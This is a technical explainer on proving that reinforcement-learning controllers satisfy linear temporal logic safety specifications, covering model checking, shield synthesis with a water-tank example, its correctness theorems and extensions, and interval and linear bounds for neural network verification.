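# Proving that learned controllers obey safety constraints in linear temporal logic: what the proof does and does not guarantee

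## What does it mean to prove that a controller obeys a temporal logic formula?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds". A controller is whatever chooses the system's actions, such as a thermostat, a program, a neural network, or a network with a filter on its output. Proving that a controller obeys an LTL formula means showing mathematically that every run of the system satisfies the formula, including runs nobody has simulated or observed. Testing cannot show this, because a system that operates indefinitely has infinitely many possible runs and tests cover only finitely many.

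Computer scientists first developed such proofs for ordinary programs and digital circuits. The need is greater for learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training, because training has a goal other than safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that reinforcement learning finds behaviour that maximises a reward and does not necessarily keep the system safe, either during training or afterwards. An engineer who wants a proof can analyse the trained network or place a component around it that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. The best-known such component is the shield, studied in a line of research from that paper to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both approaches use the same definitions of a run, a formula and a proof.

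Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to program verification. Most earlier proofs of correctness treated a program as a function that reads an input, computes, and stops with an output. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) objected that this ignores operating systems and real-time programs, which normally don't halt. For these programs, ongoing behaviour matters, such as whether the system eventually grants every request. Pnueli's model of a system consists of a set of states, a relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. An execution is a sequence of states that starts at the initial one and follows the relation. Pnueli noted that this model covers programs that drive robots as well as programs that process data, as long as time advances in discrete steps. The logic came from the tense logic that the philosopher Arthur Prior and others had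 developed since the 1950s. Pnueli's version had operators for "always" and "eventually"; "next" and "until" were added later, as Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2025 lecture.

### Traces, propositions and operators

A trace is the sequence of observed states and actions that one run produces. Most of the detail in a state is irrelevant to any given requirement, so whoever writes the requirement first chooses atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the valve is open" or "the level is below 100 litres". A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. If a tank holds 63.2 litres and its valve is open, the labelling function might return the set {open, level > 0, level < 100}. It returns the same set at 12.7 litres with the valve still open, so no formula over these propositions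 can distinguish the two levels.

After labelling, a trace is an infinite sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions that are true at step i. LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and with temporal operators. The truth conditions are these:

- An atomic proposition p is true at step i exactly when p belongs to σᵢ.
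- X φ ("next φ") is true at step i exactly when φ is true at step i + 1.
- G φ ("always φ", with G for "globally") is true at step i exactly when φ is true at every step j ≥ i.
- F φ ("eventually φ", with F for "finally") is true at step i exactly when φ is true at some step j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i exactly when ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

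A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. "Always" and "eventually" both include the present step. "Until" is stricter than in everyday English because its second condition must become true at some point. For example, a trace in which the valve stays closed forever and the tank stays full does not satisfy close U (level < 20), because the level never falls below 20. F φ ("eventually φ") is an abbreviation for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is an abbreviation for ¬F¬φ.

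A specification is the formula, or set of formulas, that the system must satisfy. It defines a set of permitted traces, and a system meets the specification when every trace the system can produce is in that set.

### A water tank with a learned valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot water storage tank that holds at most 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in; while it is closed, nothing does. Over one second the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open, and falls by 0 to 1 litre with the valve closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the level in a way that the designers do not know, which is why they want to learn an efficient valve controller instead of writing one by hand. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear,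 each new valve setting must also last at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is:

```
  G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The last two lines are the three-second rule, one for closing and one for opening. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so the closing rule applies only when the valve is open at one step and closed at the next. The valve must then stay closed for two more steps, which makes three closed steps in a row.

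Suppose the valve settings, starting at step 0, are open, open, close, close, close, open, and the valve stays open from then on. The left side of the closing rule is true only at step 1, because the valve is open at that step and closed at the next. The rule therefore requires "close" at steps 3 and 4. The left side of the opening rule is true at step 4, so that rule requires "open" at steps 6 and 7. The trace meets both requirements, so it satisfies the three-second rule. It may well violate another part of the specification, because a valve that stays open forever overflows the tank unless the outflow keeps up.

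Now suppose the settings begin open, open, close, close, open. At step 1 the closing rule again requires "close" at steps 3 and 4, but the valve is open at step 4. The implication is false at step 1, so the G formula containing it is false at step 0, and the trace violates the specification whatever the valve does afterwards.

### Safety, liveness and traces that end

All four parts of the tank's formula are safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning such that every continuation of that beginning also violates it. Safety properties are usually summarized as "something bad never happens". For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property because if the tank overflows at step 40, no later step can undo the violation.

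A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can violate it, because every finite trace can be extended to an infinite one that satisfies it. For the tank, G F open ("the valve opens again and again") is a liveness property, since a valve that has been shut for a week may still open tomorrow. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

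Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "When the level drops below 20, the valve opens within ten seconds" is a safety property because any violation occurs at an identifiable second. Some liveness requirements also depend heavily on the environment. No controller can guarantee that the tank, starting from 10 litres, eventually holds more than 50, because inflow and outflow may both remain at 1 litre per second, keeping the level constant. A controller can guarantee that the valve opens again and again, as long as the specification contains no other requirements.

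Standard LTL uses infinite traces, which suits a controller meant to run indefinitely. But training episodes and log files end, and the same formulas can mean something different on them. De Giacomo and Vardi define the finite version in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. "Always" means at every step up to and including the last, and "eventually" means no later than the last step. X φ is false at the last step for every φ, because there is no next step. G F φ and F G φ, which differ greatly on infinite traces, both mean "φ is true at the last step". De Giacomo and Vardi remark that even the word "liveness" fits badly, since a finite trace always determines whether φ eventually happened.

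A log of the tank that contains only open followed by close violates the closing rule under the finite-trace definitions, because XX close refers to a step that does not exist and is therefore false. This is a false alarm, caused by the recording ending too early. Replacing X on the right side of the rule with ¬X¬, a weaker "next" that is true at the last step, prevents it.

### Model checking

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a finite model of a system satisfies a temporal formula. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, introduced it in the early 1980s for programs with finitely many states. For an LTL formula φ, the method searches for a counterexample:

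1. Negate the formula. The traces that satisfy ¬φ are exactly the violations of φ.
2. Turn ¬φ into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. Infinite traces call for a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can read it in such a way that it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.
3. Combine the automaton with the system model. Each state of the combination, or product, is a pair of one system state and one automaton state. The two move together: the system takes a step and the automaton reads the label of that step.
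4. Search the product for a run that both parts allow. Since the product is finite, such a run exists exactly when some path leads from the start to an accepting state and some loop leads from that state back to itself.

If the search finds nothing, this proves that no trace of the model violates φ. If it finds a path and a loop, together they form a violating run that an engineer can inspect.

The second step uses a theorem from the 1980s by Vardi and Pierre Wolper that every LTL formula of length n has an equivalent Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. As Vardi summarises, the whole check then takes time m · 2^O(n) for a system with m states. Formulas tend to be short, so the exponential term is often less of a problem than the size of the model, since each component added to a system multiplies the number of states.

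Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so there is no need to look for a loop. The automaton needs only an error state, which it enters when the trace breaks the property and never leaves, and the check is whether any path in the product reaches that state. Liveness does need the loop, because a violation is an endless run in which the required event never happens. Pnueli had already given such a procedure for "whenever p, eventually q" in finite-state systems, which deletes every state where q is true and looks for an endless execution among the remaining states.

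In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues translate the safety formula into an automaton with six ordinary states and an error state. The six states record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or long enough to switch again. The automaton distinguishes only three ranges of the level (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, above 99) and allows only the middle one, so it is one litre stricter at each end than the formula. Their model of the tank has one state for each one-litre band from 0 to 99. Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 tank states gives 600 combinations, not counting error cases, which is very few for a computer.

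To check a controller, we add its choices to this product. For example, a simple hand-written rule might open the valve whenever the level is below 50 litres and close it otherwise. Suppose the tank is at 49.5 litres with the valve open. In the next second, 2 litres flow in and half a litre flows out, so the level rises to 51 and the controller closes the valve. Then 1 litre flows out each second. The level falls to 50, where the valve stays closed, and then to 49, where it reopens after only two seconds. The search would find this path to the error state, so the rule fails.

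A controller with two thresholds does better. It opens the valve when the level is below 20, closes it when the level is 80 or more, and otherwise leaves the setting alone. If the level starts between 20 and 80, it always stays between 19 and 82. When the level is just above 20 and the valve is closed, the level can drop by at most 1 litre before the controller opens the valve, after which it cannot fall. When the level is just below 80 and the valve is open, the level can rise by at most 2 litres before the controller closes the valve, after which it cannot rise. The range from 19 to 82 is an inductive invariant because it contains every starting level and no step leads out of it. The corresponding proof rule is to show that a condition holds at the start and that every transition preserves it, and Pnueli called this the universally accepted rule for such properties. The three-second rule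 follows from the flow rates. The level has to change by about 60 litres between two switches, which takes at least half a minute when the tank fills and at least a minute when it drains.

That proof depends on knowing what the controller does at each level. If the controller is a neural network, either the same search must determine which command the network gives at every level within a band, or something outside the network must restrict the commands that reach the valve.

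### Learned controllers and the form of the theorem

Reinforcement learning usually models a controller's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and the chosen action, and a reward for each transition. The probabilities do not depend on earlier history. In the tank, the actions are "open" and "close", the probabilities describe how the inflow and outflow vary, and the reward could be higher when the heater uses less energy. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total of future rewards.

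The learned component is the part of the system that this training produces. For the tank, it would typically be a neural network that takes in the level and perhaps other readings and outputs a valve command. Training sets the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, and there is no written pair of thresholds that an engineer could check by eye.

A proof about every possible run depends on which next states are possible, not on their exact probabilities. A run that ends in an overflow violates G(level < 100) even if its chance is one in a million. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore replace the MDP with an abstraction, a finite automaton that must accept every trace the MDP can produce and may accept others. A formula that holds for every trace the automaton accepts also holds for every trace of the MDP, so the extra traces can make a proof harder to find but cannot make it wrong.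 If the model omits something the tank can do, however, the proof does not cover that behavior, and the tank could violate the formula.

The theorem that results has the same form whether the proof concerns a hand-written rule, a network or a network inside a shield:

*For every behaviour of the environment that the environment model allows, the trace that the controller and the environment produce together satisfies the formula.*

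Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trace that the MDP, their shield and the learner can jointly produce satisfies the specification. The proof shows that the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction has reached its own, which requires the environment to do something the model rules out. For example, if the pressure in the water main rises and the open valve starts to let in 3 litres per second, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this tank.

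## How is a shield built, and what exactly is proved about it?

A shield is a component between a controller and its environment that lets an action through only if the specification can still be satisfied afterwards, whatever the environment does next. An engineer computes the shield from the specification and a model of the environment before training starts. The computation does not depend on the learner, so the same shield works for a neural network, a table of values or a program that picks actions at random.

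The idea of a shield came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of chip designs that were too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may depend on sensors, the time of day and the weather, but the shield doesn't need any of that information. It reads the controller's output and replaces it within the same step, but only if the output would break a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted this to reinforcement learning and added a model of the environment, because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what happens in the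 environment afterwards.

### The safety game

The construction starts from the specification automaton, which enters its error state when the trace violates the formula, and the abstraction, which enters its own when the environment does something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues combine them into a safety game, in which one player tries to remain in a set of safe states forever and the other tries to force a way out. The game has these parts:

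- A state is a pair (q, m), where q is a state of the specification automaton and m is a state of the abstraction.
- The players alternate. The controller chooses an action, and the environment answers with the next observation, such as a new water level.
- Both automata read the action and the observation and move together.
- A state is safe if q is not the specification's error state, or if m is the abstraction's error state.

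Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possibility, because a strategy that works against the worst sequence of inflows and outflows also works against any other.

The tank has 600 such pairs, not counting error cases. All pairs in which the water or the valve has broken the specification can be merged into one error state, and all pairs in which the abstraction has failed into one "paradise" state, from which the controller always wins. The game therefore has 602 states.

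### Finding the winning region

In some safe states, it is already too late for the controller to guarantee that it will avoid unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the controller has a strategy that keeps the game in safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

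To compute W, start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove the losing ones:

```
W₀   = the set of safe states
Wᵢ₊₁ = the states g in Wᵢ that have at least one action
       after which every possible next state is in Wᵢ
```

The sets can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining set is W. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes an efficient way to compute it. The algorithm keeps a list of the remaining actions for each state. When a list becomes empty, that state is losing, and the algorithm deletes every action in its predecessors that could lead to it. This may empty more lists. The process must end because each action can be deleted from each state only once.

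The lower end of the tank is small enough to work through by hand. "Band 3" means a level of at least 3 and less than 4 litres, and the specification automaton treats a level below 1 litre as an error.

1. Consider band 1 with a valve that has been closed for only one or two seconds. The three-second rule requires it to stay closed, and the level may then fall below 1 litre. Both of these states are losing.
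2. Consider band 2 with a valve that has been closed for one second. It must stay closed, and the level may fall into band 1 with the valve closed for two seconds, which is losing. This state is therefore losing too.
3. Consider band 3 with a valve that has been open long enough to switch. Closing it may lead to band 2 with the valve closed for one second, which is losing. Leaving it open is still possible, so the state stays in the winning region but "close" is no longer allowed there.

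Closing the valve is safe from band 4 upwards, because even if the level drops by a litre in each of the next three seconds, it will still be at least 1 litre when the valve can open again.

The shield follows directly from W. In each state it allows exactly those actions after which every possible next state is in W. For a tank valve that is free to switch, this gives four thresholds:

| Valve now | Level | Action the shield removes | Reason |
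|---|---|---|---|
| closed | above 93 litres | open | 93 + 3×2 = 99 |
| open | below 4 litres | close | 4 − 3×1 = 1 |
| open | above 97 litres | open | 97 + 2 = 99 |
| closed | below 2 litres | close | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the thresholds 93 and 4, and the other two follow from the same calculation. When the level becomes too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. For two seconds after any switch, it allows only the current setting. Otherwise the learner chooses the setting, which gives it far more freedom than a hand-written rule that always switches at 20 and 80 litres would. If heating is cheapest at around 10 litres, the learner can keep the tank there.

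### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

An engineer can put the shield before or after the learner. A preemptive shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of allowed actions at each step, from which it must choose. The learner is then effectively working in an MDP without the dangerous actions.

A post-posed shield comes after the learner. It passes on the learner's chosen action if that action is allowed and otherwise substitutes an allowed one. The learner does not need to be changed, so the shield also works with a network that has finished training. The 2018 conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues describes only this design.

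When the shield replaces an action during training, the proposed action never reaches the environment, so the training algorithm needs another way to assign it a reward. It can penalize the proposed action, which teaches the learner to avoid it but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. Or it can give the proposed action the reward that the substitute earned, but then nothing trains the learner to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

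The learner can also rank several actions instead of choosing one. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses an unranked action only if every ranked one is unsafe. This reduces the shield's influence on behaviour, and one step can produce several updates to the policy.

The shield does not prevent learning from converging. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield and an MDP together form another MDP, so an algorithm that provably converges on every MDP also converges on this one. This requires that the rule for choosing substitutes stay fixed over time and, in general, that the learner observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, a learner that observes only the level has no information about how long the valve has held its setting, so at 50 litres it could not predict whether the command "close" would work.

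### The correctness and minimal-interference theorems

The correctness theorem guarantees that every joint trace satisfies the specification, as long as the abstraction covers everything the MDP can do. It also guarantees that the shield leaves at least one action available at every step.

The proof uses the winning region W as an inductive invariant. The game starts in W, since otherwise no shield would exist. From any state in W, the shield allows only actions whose every possible outcome is also in W. By the definition of W, each of its states has at least one such action, so the shield can always allow one. The game therefore stays in W, where every state is safe.

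The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the allowed actions. The theorem therefore holds from the first step of training, when choices may be almost random, and even if training goes badly.

A shield that always kept the valve in one fixed safe routine would also be correct, but it would leave nothing to learn. The minimal-interference theorem rules out such unnecessary restrictions. It guarantees that the shield blocks an action only if there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which a violation would have a nonzero probability after that action, whatever the learner did afterwards.

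To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an MDP. From each state and action, it moves with equal probability to each next state the abstraction allows, so every finite sequence of events that the abstraction permits has a positive probability. If the shield blocked the action, the environment must be able to force a violation after that action is taken. Since the specification is a safety property, that violation occurs after finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability.

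"Minimal" here is relative to the abstraction. If the households connected to the real tank always drew at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, because the level could reach at most 94 + 3×1.5 = 98.5 litres. The shield blocks it anyway, because the model allows an outflow of zero. A more precise model would give a more permissive shield. The theorem also does not depend on how likely a violation is. Other shields, including those in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow violations up to a chosen probability.

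### Why behaviour outside the model counts as a win

The safe states include every pair in which the abstraction has reached its error state, so the controller wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model excludes. Without this rule the game would be unwinnable, because the environment could send 100 litres into the tank in one second, and no valve controller could prevent an overflow. The theorem assumes that the environment fits the model, and the rule builds that assumption into the game, so the controller only has to succeed in such environments.

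With the shield in place, the specification automaton cannot reach its error state unless the abstraction has reached its own. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if the abstraction reaches its error state in the field, the abstraction is incorrect. If a tank overflows despite a correctly implemented shield with accurate sensors, the water must have moved in a way the model ruled out, either in that second or in an earlier one.

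After such an event, the shield allows every action, because every action from the paradise state leads back to that state, which belongs to W. Suppose the pressure in the water main rises and the level jumps from 50 to 53 litres in one second. The tank is only half full, and the old thresholds might still prevent an overflow, but a shield built exactly as defined no longer blocks any action. An engineer can add an alarm or restart the game from the level now observed, but the theorem does not cover what happens next.

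### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated domains on a desktop computer:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On a 9×9 grid it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps; computing the shield took 2 seconds. On a 15×9 grid it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent; this took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and shielded learners tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the optimal path.
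- **Car.** A neural network learned to steer a car around a block without hitting the walls. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and the specification also prohibited surfacing without divers while there was enough oxygen. The shielded learner did not violate either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. The paper gives no synthesis time.
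- **Water tank.** Computing the shield took less than a second. Learners with and without it both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

The 2018 version by Alshiekh and colleagues replaces Seaquest with a maze modelled on Pac-Man. Its shield took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

These runs had no violations, as the theorem implies when the simulator fits the model, and the grid worlds used exact models. The experiments add information about how much computation shielding takes and how quickly the learners learn. In every domain, the shield needed only a small model. In Seaquest, for example, the learner saw only screen images, but the shield took depth, oxygen and the number of divers straight from the simulator. Tools have since made such experiments easier to set up. *Easy-to-Use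 Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, which computes shields and applies them to learners through a Python interface.

### Which properties a wrapper can enforce

All of these specifications were safety properties. Research on computer security had already shown why a component that watches a run and intervenes is best suited to them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a policy that compares different runs, such as a ban on information flowing from one variable to another. It has no access to future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that can be enforced within these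 limits is a safety property.

Schneider notes that the reverse does not hold, because some safety properties have no such monitor. For example, "the tank never runs dry" is a safety property, but halting the valve controller does not stop people from drawing water. A wrapper can veto only the actions that pass through it, so it must veto them early enough to prevent events it cannot veto. A shield therefore needs an environment model and a winning region.

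Monitors with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require the monitor to be sound, so that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of runs that were already valid. They prove that edit automata can enforce a class they call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class contains every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

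For example, no finite run permanently violates the rule "every purchase is eventually followed by a payment", so a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can hold back each purchase until the payment arrives and then release both, so a purchase that is never paid for never takes effect.

That method works for shop orders but not for a valve, because the level keeps changing while the monitor waits. Bloem and colleagues reject halting, buffering and inserting steps for the same reason. Their shield can change an action, but it must output one at every step, without delay and without knowing future inputs.

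### Liveness and the cost of synthesis

For a safety specification, a shield can check each action by whether it leaves the winning region, but this test is not enough for liveness. For example, G F open requires the valve to open infinitely often. Keeping the valve closed for one more second never makes it impossible to open later, so a shield that blocks only irreversible mistakes would never intervene, even if the learner violated the requirement by keeping the valve closed forever. The shield must eventually force the valve open, but there is no single correct time to do so.

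*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for all ω-regular specifications, those that Büchi automata can express, including every LTL formula. It uses strategy templates, which describe infinitely many winning strategies at once and mark where on a known transition graph progress must eventually happen. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single strategy. While the system runs, the shield checks the history for a lack of progress, and an engineer can make it intervene more or less aggressively. The paper applies these shields to policies that have already been trained.

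Synthesis for full LTL is also computationally demanding. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether a controller exists for an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, whose correct next state may depend on how the trace continues. A game requires a deterministic automaton, because the controller must act before the future is known, and making the automaton deterministic can add the second exponential. Safety formulas have the same worst case, although the tank's formula needs only six states and an error state.

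One way around this cost is to restrict the form of the specification. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL whose formulas say that if the environment keeps certain assumptions, the controller achieves certain goals. Both sides can contain safety requirements and requirements that something happens again and again. Their recurring parts have this form:

```
(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)
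```

Solving the resulting game takes time polynomial in its number of states. No tank controller can guarantee on its own that the level exceeds 50 litres infinitely often. A controller can do so if the available inflow exceeds the outflow by at least a litre per second infinitely often, by holding the valve open until the level passes 50.

If the assumption fails, the implication is true whatever the controller does. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects such failures at runtime. It then repairs the specification using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, and weakens the specification's goals only when necessary. After a repair, the guarantee applies to the repaired formula, so an operator who relied on the original needs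 to know what changed.

### When no shield exists

A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. It is realizable if a controller can satisfy it against every behaviour the environment model allows. A shield requires realizability, which in the safety game means the starting state belongs to W.

Changing the tank's three-second rule to a one-minute rule shows the difference. Opening the valve is then never safe, because an open valve can add 120 litres in a minute, but keeping it closed can let the tank run dry, so no shield exists. The specification is still satisfiable, because if the valve stays open and inflow and outflow both stay at 1 litre per second, the level never changes.

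When synthesis fails, the engineer needs to know why. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a short sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In the paper's example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller chooses an integer y. The specification requires that if x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1, and that if x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x. The environment can force a violation by choosing 1 and then 2, because no integer y at the second step is both greater than 1 and less than 2.

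Their method writes out k copies of the specification, one for each step, and uses a solver to check whether some sequence of environment moves leads to a violation whatever the controller does. In the example, it finds no such sequence for k = 1 and finds the sequence above for k = 2. Some failures occur only if the environment reacts to the controller. In the one-minute tank, a natural explanation is "draw no water while the valve is open, and draw a litre per second while it is closed". Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation conditional because it depends on the valve. The search for conditional explanations is complete up to the chosen length k.

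### Continuous states and higher-order limits

Dividing the tank's level into 100 bands takes little computation because the level is a single number. A robot with six variables, each divided into 100 bands, would have 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. A finite set of actions is also awkward for machines that can steer or accelerate by any amount. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists several extensions of the method, including shields for partially observable environments, for infinite or continuous domains, and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching.

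*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses LTL modulo theories, an extension of LTL whose basic statements can be arithmetic, such as v > 2.5. Before deployment, the method checks that the shield is "proper", meaning that it can find a safe action in every state. For some formulas, this check reduces to a finite game once each arithmetic statement is replaced with a true-or-false variable and a formula is added to record which combinations are possible.

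Continuous actions also allow a smaller correction. Suppose there were no three-second rule and the tank's valve could open partway, with an opening of *a* letting in up to 2*a* litres per second. If the learner proposed an opening of 0.8 at 98 litres, the level could rise to 99.6. A shield that returns the closest safe action would choose 0.5, which keeps the level at or below 99, instead of closing the valve completely.

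Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that uses distance measurements to navigate among unknown obstacles. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%, and the collision rate did not settle at zero with further training. They report that the shield ensured safety without reducing the success rate. The realizability check is not guaranteed to finish for every formula. It is guaranteed to finish for a fragment of the logic in which the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter for the formula. The water tank, as described, does not meet that condition because the next second's outflow is unknown.

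Cano and colleagues also extend shields to limit how fast things change. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast, and its passengers also need limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With one step per unit of time, speed is the difference between two consecutive positions, s₃ − s₂. Acceleration is the difference between two consecutive speeds, s₃ − 2s₂ + s₁, and jerk depends on four positions. A limit of order k, where speed has order 1, depends on k + 1 consecutive states.

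A simple solution is to treat the last k + 1 states as one state of a larger game and solve that game as usual. Cano and colleagues prove that storing k states is enough, because the next state is the (k + 1)th, and that some specifications need all k. To prove the second claim, they use a game in which the environment reveals a bit and the controller must reproduce it after passing through k − 1 identical positions. A controller that stores only k − 1 states no longer has the bit by then.

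They also solve the limits in stages, starting with position and then adding speed, acceleration and so on, and discard losing cases before each new stage. On a 40×40 grid with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, storing k + 1 states took 39.7 seconds, storing k took 1.92 seconds, and the staged method took 1.37 seconds. On a 470×120 grid with a fourth limit, on the rate of change of jerk, storing k + 1 states exceeded the one-minute time limit, while storing k took 48.1 seconds and the staged method took 19.1 seconds. The staged method helps most when the early limits rule out many states, and in that test they ruled out about 89%. On a 540×120 grid with looser limits, they ruled out none, and all three methods ran out of time.

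## How can a temporal property be proved of the neural network itself?

A shield's guarantee holds for any network, but an engineer may still want a proof about the trained network itself, perhaps to find out whether it needs a shield or because there is no time to run one before every action. "Neural network verification" covers two different tasks here.

Proving an input-output property means showing that, for every input in a set P, a single evaluation of the network gives an output in a set Q. An example is "At every level below 4 litres, the network opens the valve", which contains no temporal operators and requires no assumptions about inflow or outflow. Proving a closed-loop property, such as G(level < 100), means showing that it holds for the traces that the network and its environment produce together. Such a proof typically combines many input-output proofs with an environment model.

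### Bounding a network's outputs

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines the input-output task in the usual way. A verifier receives the network, a condition on the inputs and a description of the unwanted outputs, and searches for a permitted input that leads to an unwanted output. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

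Suppose training has produced this very small controller for the tank:

```
y = 5 − ReLU(0.1·level − 1)
```

The controller opens the valve when y is positive and closes it otherwise. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x). A unit is active when its input is positive and passes that input on unchanged. It is inactive when its input is negative and outputs 0. With one unit, a little algebra shows that the valve opens below 60 litres and closes at 60 or above. Larger networks contain hundreds to millions of such units in layers, with each unit receiving a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and nobody can do this algebra for them by hand.

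The simplest automatic method is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network and calculate the range of possible results at each stage. These are called interval bounds:

| Level | 0.1·level − 1 | After the ReLU | y | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1 to −0.6 | 0 | 5 | open |
| 93 to 100 | 8.3 to 9 | 8.3 to 9 | −4 to −3.3 | close |
| 50 to 62 | 4 to 5.2 | 4 to 5.2 | −0.2 to 1 | undecided |

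The top two rows are proofs, so they cover every level in the range, including those that never came up in training. They show that the network never gives "close" below 4 litres or "open" above 93, which are the limits at which the tank's shield may have to block those commands.

Interval bounds become loose when several units depend on the same input. Suppose a larger network contains the difference d = ReLU(0.1·level − 1) − ReLU(0.1·level − 2), and the level is between 15 and 30 litres. The first term lies between 0.5 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 2 for d. The true range is 0.5 to 1. The interval calculation combines the highest value of one term with the lowest value of the other, although these occur at different levels.

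Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. Between 15 and 30 litres the first unit is always active, so it equals 0.1·level − 1. The second may be active or inactive, but its output never rises above the straight line level/15 − 1, which joins its values at the two ends, and never falls below the line 0.1·level − 2. Subtracting gives:

```
d ≥ (0.1·level − 1) − (level/15 − 1)  = level/30 ≥ 0.5
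d ≤ (0.1·level − 1) − (0.1·level − 2) = 1
```

In this case the result is exact, but that depends on a good choice of the lower line. The constant 0 is also a valid lower bound for the second unit, and using it would give only d ≤ 2. Some verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of these lines by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

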